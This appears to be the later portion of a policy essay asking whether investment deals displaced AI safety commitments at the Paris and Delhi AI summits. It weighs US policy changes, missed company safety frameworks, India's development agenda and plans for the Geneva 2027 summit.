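- Nolan counts 88 countries and international organisations together.
- The Asia Group counts 89 countries and organisations.
- Sunil Abraham's website's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* counts 88 countries plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.
- EnterpriseAM, citing India's Press Information Bureau, counts 89 countries plus two organisations.

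The totals therefore run from 88 to 91. Most of the difference comes from whether a source includes the two organisations in its main figure or adds them separately. A late endorsement could explain the rest. The figures for Paris also differ, at 60 or 61.

By any count, the Delhi declaration had about 50% more signatories than the Paris one. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris along with Britain, signed in Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global rules. The Delhi text was easy to accept on those terms because it was nonbinding and included nothing for the companies building the most capable models to do.

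## Did deal-making displace safety as industry's main contribution?

Critics of the Paris and Delhi summits often argue that deal-making pushed safety aside. They are claiming that investment got more attention than safety, that companies offered less on safety than before, and that the deals caused this decline. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. Newspapers could lead with data centres while companies went on making safety promises, and companies could promise less for a reason unrelated to investment, such as a new US government that had stopped asking for such promises.

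### What got the attention?

Hosts, companies and the press presented investment as industry's most important contribution at the Paris and Delhi summits. At Bletchley the headline contribution had been access to models for testing, and at Seoul it had been the safety commitments made by sixteen companies. Macron presented his €109 billion in investment on national television the night before the Paris summit, and Vaishnaw raised his investment total during the week of the Delhi summit.

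Perrigo (2026) wrote in Time (*World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*) that the Delhi summit, like the Paris one, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host's AI industry as a diplomatic meeting. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talked mostly about India's opportunities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that advanced AI might bring India economic growth of 25% a year, which he conceded might "sound absurd". The three executives also warned of dangers, but the hall was more than half empty after sudden entry restrictions.

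In Fortune, Nolan called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Some policymakers there thought priorities had begun to shift from governance to commerce at the Paris summit. Mark Surman, president of the software organisation Mozilla, told her the photo opportunities were misleading and that he had seen real enthusiasm away from the cameras for open-source and locally adapted AI.

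In Paris, people who wanted to discuss severe risks had to hastily organise their own presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of Bletchley, was given a back room. A year later in Delhi, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was due to speak about it at the Canadian Embassy, but he got stuck in traffic and addressed the audience over a blurry video link, Nolan reports.

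Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that discussion of risk was "excised" from the Paris summit. That is too strong, because speakers discussed the frameworks in at least one session. But Alanoca and Okolo (2026), who mainly want a larger role for civil society, also saw a move away from safety. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings commentary, they describe Delhi as continuing the shift at Paris from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. They also note that side events such as AI Safety Connect have become more established as the official programme has narrowed.

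The governments' declarations also mentioned safety less with each summit. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at Delhi. These counts measure what governments chose to emphasise, not how much companies offered.

### Who organised the 793 events in Delhi?

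In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Gupta (2026) tried to measure who controlled the Delhi programme. Government bodies helped to organise about 40% of the 793 public events he examined, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Gupta also points out that chief executives had a round table and a plenary session with national leaders, while trade unionists and human rights groups had nothing comparable.

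Gupta published the analysis on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, so it describes only the advertised programme. Some panels went ahead without all their speakers, and organisers announced some times and places very late.

More importantly, Gupta mostly counted organisers, and who organises a session is a poor guide to its subject. A ministry can run a session on dangerous models, and a company can run one on how it tests them. He also did what he calls a "rough" keyword analysis of the programme. He found words such as "growth" and "infrastructure" throughout, while "human rights", "bias" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main plenaries. He gives no counts, and the missing words he lists concern rights and discrimination rather than severe risks from frontier models. He doesn't analyse Paris or Seoul in the same way, so his figures can't show a change.

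During the summit, Sinha cited an analysis of the programme by the Internet Freedom Foundation, whose founding director is Gupta. Alanoca and Okolo cite Sinha, so these three criticisms of the programme probably depend on one piece of research. That research is decent evidence that government and industry dominated the programme, but it does not show whether companies used their sessions to make deals or to discuss safety.

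### Did companies offer less on safety?

Companies made weaker new promises after Seoul. Neither Paris nor Delhi produced a new commitment on severe risks.

Paris looks better judged by what companies delivered, because several published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul just before it opened. A published framework is worth more to the public than a promise to write one. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before Paris, argues that regular summits kept companies to their promises and strengthened their internal safety teams. Two of the memo's many authors worked at Google DeepMind, so they were well placed to know but also had an interest in a favourable account.

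The hotel presentations also suggest that companies were still contributing safety work at Paris, even as attention moved elsewhere. Their subjects included companies' safety frameworks, though safety work had little place on the main stage.

Companies offered less at Delhi by either measure. No deadline on severe risks fell due, and the new commitments did not cover those risks. Some Seoul signatories still had not published the frameworks they had promised, and most published frameworks lacked measurable limits on risk. Companies could have agreed to fix both problems by the Geneva summit.

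At least one large developer, Anthropic, had asked for more attention to safety. After the Paris summit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks of AI should be among the "central features of the next summit", according to Hersey (2025, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*). Anthropic then signed the same modest commitments in Delhi as everyone else. It might have accepted a stronger text if India had proposed one, but it could also have made a stronger promise on its own.

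### Did the companies with the money drop their safety promises?

There is little sign at Paris of the simplest form of displacement, in which a company announces a data centre instead of making a safety promise, because most of the large investors there did not develop frontier models. MGX, Brookfield, Digital Realty and Apollo had made no safety promises at Seoul. Amazon and Mistral were the only Seoul signatories on Reuters' list of investors, and Amazon published its safety framework at about the time of the summit.

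Mistral fits the displacement claim better. It announced a data centre and several deals in the week it missed the deadline, and France, as host, had good reason not to embarrass it. But Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu also published nothing, and France was not promoting them as its champions, so companies evidently missed the deadline for other reasons too.

Delhi had a similar division of labour. Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion of the $240 billion on the Indian government's March list, and neither was a named signatory of the Seoul safety commitments or the Delhi company commitments. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed both sets of commitments, but their largest Indian pledges dated from 2025. Repeating those pledges seems unlikely to have stopped them from making new safety commitments.

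Deals could still have displaced safety by changing the host government's priorities. A president who wants a company's investment may avoid making awkward requests of it, and a leader who spends the morning discussing data centres has less time to discuss safety testing. This is more plausible, but it would leave little evidence in public documents.

The closest thing to direct evidence is that investment and lighter regulation were discussed together at Paris. OpenAI said there that Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it overhauled its rules, Hersey reports. Von der Leyen promised to cut bureaucracy, and within hours the European Commission said it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The investors behind the EU AI Champions Initiative also wanted simpler rules.

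This evidence is suggestive, but the Commission was already under heavy pressure to make Europe more competitive, and it is unlikely to have abandoned a directive because of one company's remarks that week. A law on compensation also differs from a developer's promise to test for severe risks. The episode is better evidence that the hope of investment weakened European regulation than that it weakened the companies' own promises.

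Britain held separate safety and investment summits in 2023, which shows that a government can seek both safety promises and investment. But because the summits were separate, ministers didn't have to choose which goal to feature more prominently.

In Delhi, companies made promises about usage data and under-represented languages instead of severe risks. Both topics were priorities of the Indian government, which had deliberately moved the discussion away from frontier models before the summit, according to Singh and Bharadwaj's collection. India's development agenda therefore explains the content of the commitments better than Reliance's and Adani's data centres do.

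### What else could explain the change?

Several other things changed between 2023 and 2026. Their dates rule some of them out as causes of what happened at Paris.

| Explanation | When it began | Could it explain Paris? | Could it explain Delhi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wanted growth and access to AI | 2024 or earlier | Yes | Yes |
| A new US administration opposed safety rules | January 2025 | In part | Yes |
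| Britain turned from safety to security | February 2025, just after Paris | Barely | In part |
| Most states have little leverage over developers | Before Bletchley | Only with the change in Washington | Only with the change in Washington |
| Safety duties moved into law | August 2025 in the EU; January 2026 in California | No | In part |

The change of administration in Washington was probably the main reason companies stopped making new promises on severe risks. When the Paris summit opened, Trump had been president for three weeks and had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. His vice president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he wanted to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. Most of the leading developers are American, and they had less reason to promise more once their own government had made clear that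 it was not interested.

American officials also seem to have influenced the governments' text. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. An early draft committed governments to monitoring the companies' earlier promises, but the final version only "noted" them, according to Hersey. It is unclear who asked for that change. But if the Times was right, the best-documented removal of safety from the Paris agenda came from diplomatic pressure rather than an investment deal.

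The change of US administration does not fully explain the Paris summit's shift away from safety, because France had renamed the summit and widened its agenda before Trump took office. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) also attributes the shift to new leadership in Brussels. That explanation is less convincing, because von der Leyen had led the European Commission since 2019 and its priorities had changed more than its leadership.

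Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June. Britain's decision came too late to shape the French agenda, although the thinking behind it may have been older. The decision also narrowed Britain's interest in safety but didn't end it. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the statement did too little on national security, and both institutes still test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By Delhi, however, Britain was willing to sign a declaration that didn't mention safety, so the summits had lost their original advocate for safety.

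One reason the other governments did not take over, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo, is that companies develop frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so nothing forces those two countries to involve anyone else. On this view, a host such as France or India can get a data centre from industry more easily than a safety concession.

Leicht is right about the imbalance, but it was much the same in 2023, when companies agreed to let governments test their models. Washington's support had changed since then. Smaller countries could win promises from American companies as long as the US government wanted those promises too. At Delhi, Michael Kratsios told delegates that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". He did not rule out voluntary promises, and India had some leverage as Anthropic's second-largest market.

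The growth of safety law is the most encouraging explanation. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so repeating that promise in Delhi would have added little for those companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the earlier summit commitments, according to Velasco and colleagues, so some of what companies offered at Seoul had moved into regulation. But these rules came after Paris and don't cover every developer. India could still have asked the companies that had missed the Seoul deadline when they would publish their safety frameworks.

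The hosts' wish for growth could have produced both the deals and the quieter treatment of safety, which makes it harder to tell whether the deals displaced safety. If it produced both, the deals would be a result of the same wish, not the cause of the change. If Macron had announced no investment, Vance would still have given his speech and France would still have wanted to discuss jobs and culture. Companies might have had a more prominent place to present their safety frameworks, but there is little reason to think they would have made stronger promises.

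### The case for the wider agenda

Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India disputes the assumption that severe risks should have stayed at the centre of the summits. In her introduction to the Carnegie collection, she argues that bringing AI to people whom existing technology serves badly is a legitimate purpose for global cooperation, and that countries need not settle every safety question first. Most governments will never host a frontier developer, but they have to decide whether to use AI in their clinics and courts. The earlier summits gave them little help with that decision.

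The Global AI Impact Commons, a result of the Delhi summit, collects examples of AI projects that have worked, with details of their cost and staffing. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that is now being piloted in Africa, where many countries share India's common-law tradition. A health or justice ministry could learn more from such an entry than from a company's threshold for biological weapons risk.

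Data centres can be part of this agenda too. India produces nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to an essay in the same collection. Local computing could help Indian researchers train and test their own models. The people who negotiate for land and electricity at Microsoft probably aren't the ones who test its models, so a company can build more data centres without doing less safety work.

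Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, welcomed India's emphasis on "welfare for all". She told Perrigo that no credible AI summit in the West would have used such a slogan, and that she liked being able to discuss happiness and flourishing seriously. The Delhi organisers also gave safety some attention. A working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing tools for countries that could not easily build their own.

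These are strong arguments for Singh's agenda. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) makes a weaker version of them when it approves of the move away from "theoretical hazards". Some of those hazards are no longer theoretical, since Mistral now advertises that its model can reproduce real software vulnerabilities. A cyberattack would harm an Indian hospital whether or not India had developed the model used in it.

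The deals may not have served the wider agenda well, either. In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, published by the AI Now Institute, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) have little sympathy for talk of superintelligence but also object to the investment-led approach at Delhi. They argue that companies and governments used the language of public benefit to sell more AI, but think campaigners might still put that language to better use. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo that she was "still waiting" for discussions of job losses, electricity and the effects on artists.

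The two aims can conflict over water. The Carnegie collection estimates that an Indian data centre uses 25.5 million litres a year for each megawatt of capacity. At that rate, Adani's planned growth from 2 GW to 5 GW would require another 76 billion litres a year, in a country where almost 600 million people already face serious water shortages. Newer cooling systems may need much less, but a summit devoted to the poorest users of AI should have spent more time on who would supply the water. The Impact Commons also still needs stable funding.

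### Why keep a summit for advanced AI?

Velasco and colleagues answer Singh's argument without rejecting her aims. They point out that the UN, the OECD and the G7 already discuss AI's wider effects, while no other international forum concentrates on the most capable systems. If the summits become another set of general AI conferences, no international forum will focus on those systems.

They also warned, before Paris, that a wider agenda could draw in many more technology companies and shift attention away from the few that develop advanced AI. That is a fair description of what happened. A meeting that includes Brookfield, Reliance and hundreds of exhibitors is poorly suited to questioning five or six laboratories about their tests.

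One proposed solution is a summit with two tracks. Countries with advanced AI capabilities would discuss the governance of frontier models with the leading companies. The host would run a broader track on AI in the public interest and invite whichever countries it liked. Officials would also meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises. Such meetings might have exposed the missing frameworks well before Delhi.

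The drawback is that the countries on the frontier track would choose the hosts and set that track's agenda. India might qualify, but most of the countries Singh has in mind would have little say over the models they depend on. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving some seats to countries that only use frontier models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks a summit covering extreme risks, growth and inclusion would produce weak results on all of them, so he would separate the subjects completely. He prefers a smaller process led at first by the British and American institutes. This might appeal more to Washington, because rules for a few advanced models would burden the economy less than rules for AI in general.

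His process would be easier to keep separate from trade fairs, but it might lose the deadline that made Seoul effective. Companies hurried to publish their frameworks because heads of government were about to meet in Paris, and technical officials would struggle to create the same pressure. The two-track summit would keep that pressure, provided the host gives the safety track a proper place. Paris already had two tracks in practice, one of which was held in hotels.

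### What is planned for Geneva?

Switzerland will hold the next summit at Geneva's Palexpo conference centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to encourage its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

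Officials are therefore using the word "safe" again, but safe use is a broader and vaguer aim than safe development of frontier models. In July, the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted developing countries to take part and governance to work in practice. None of these plans yet includes a new commitment from companies on severe risks, although the government has left room to adapt the agenda.

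The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to prepare the summit. Her background suits a proposal in the Carnegie collection's essay on safety, which suggests that Switzerland start talks on an institution like CERN to audit AI models independently. Countries that cannot afford to test frontier models could then share the results. Such an institution would serve Singh's agenda as well as the safety campaigners', but Switzerland has not adopted it as a goal.

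The Geneva summit will probably be smaller than Delhi's. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors are to have no influence on its direction, official agenda or political results. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that in September Federal Councillor Albert Rösti was confident the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget. Contributors to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) thought Switzerland's advantage lay in bringing people together and in practical governance, since it could not compete on scale.

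The sponsorship rule prevents companies from buying a place on the agenda, but Switzerland can still court investors. The industry association digitalswitzerland is an official partner and plans a large side event, according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The association's national action plan is meant to present the country as a "trustworthy hub for AI investments", according to its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*. If companies announce their deals at the side event and the main summit is kept for governance, the arrangement in Geneva would resemble Britain's in 2023.

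The Geneva summit would be a useful test of the displacement claim. If deals stay in the background and companies still promise nothing new on severe risks, politics in Washington and the lack of leverage will look like better explanations than displacement. If the deals are large and companies also agree to measurable thresholds, then investment doesn't have to crowd out safety. Few deals and stronger promises would best fit the displacement claim, but even that result would be ambiguous, because a host that avoids deals may care more about safety.

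The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo (2026) reports. CEPA, an American think tank, expects the agenda of future summits to depend on countries that can offer computing, training and finance, and the Emirates can offer all three. The Technology Innovation Institute, one of the Emirati signatories at Seoul, had not published its framework as of December 2025. If it still hasn't by 2028, the Emirati hosts will face the same choice France faced with Mistral.
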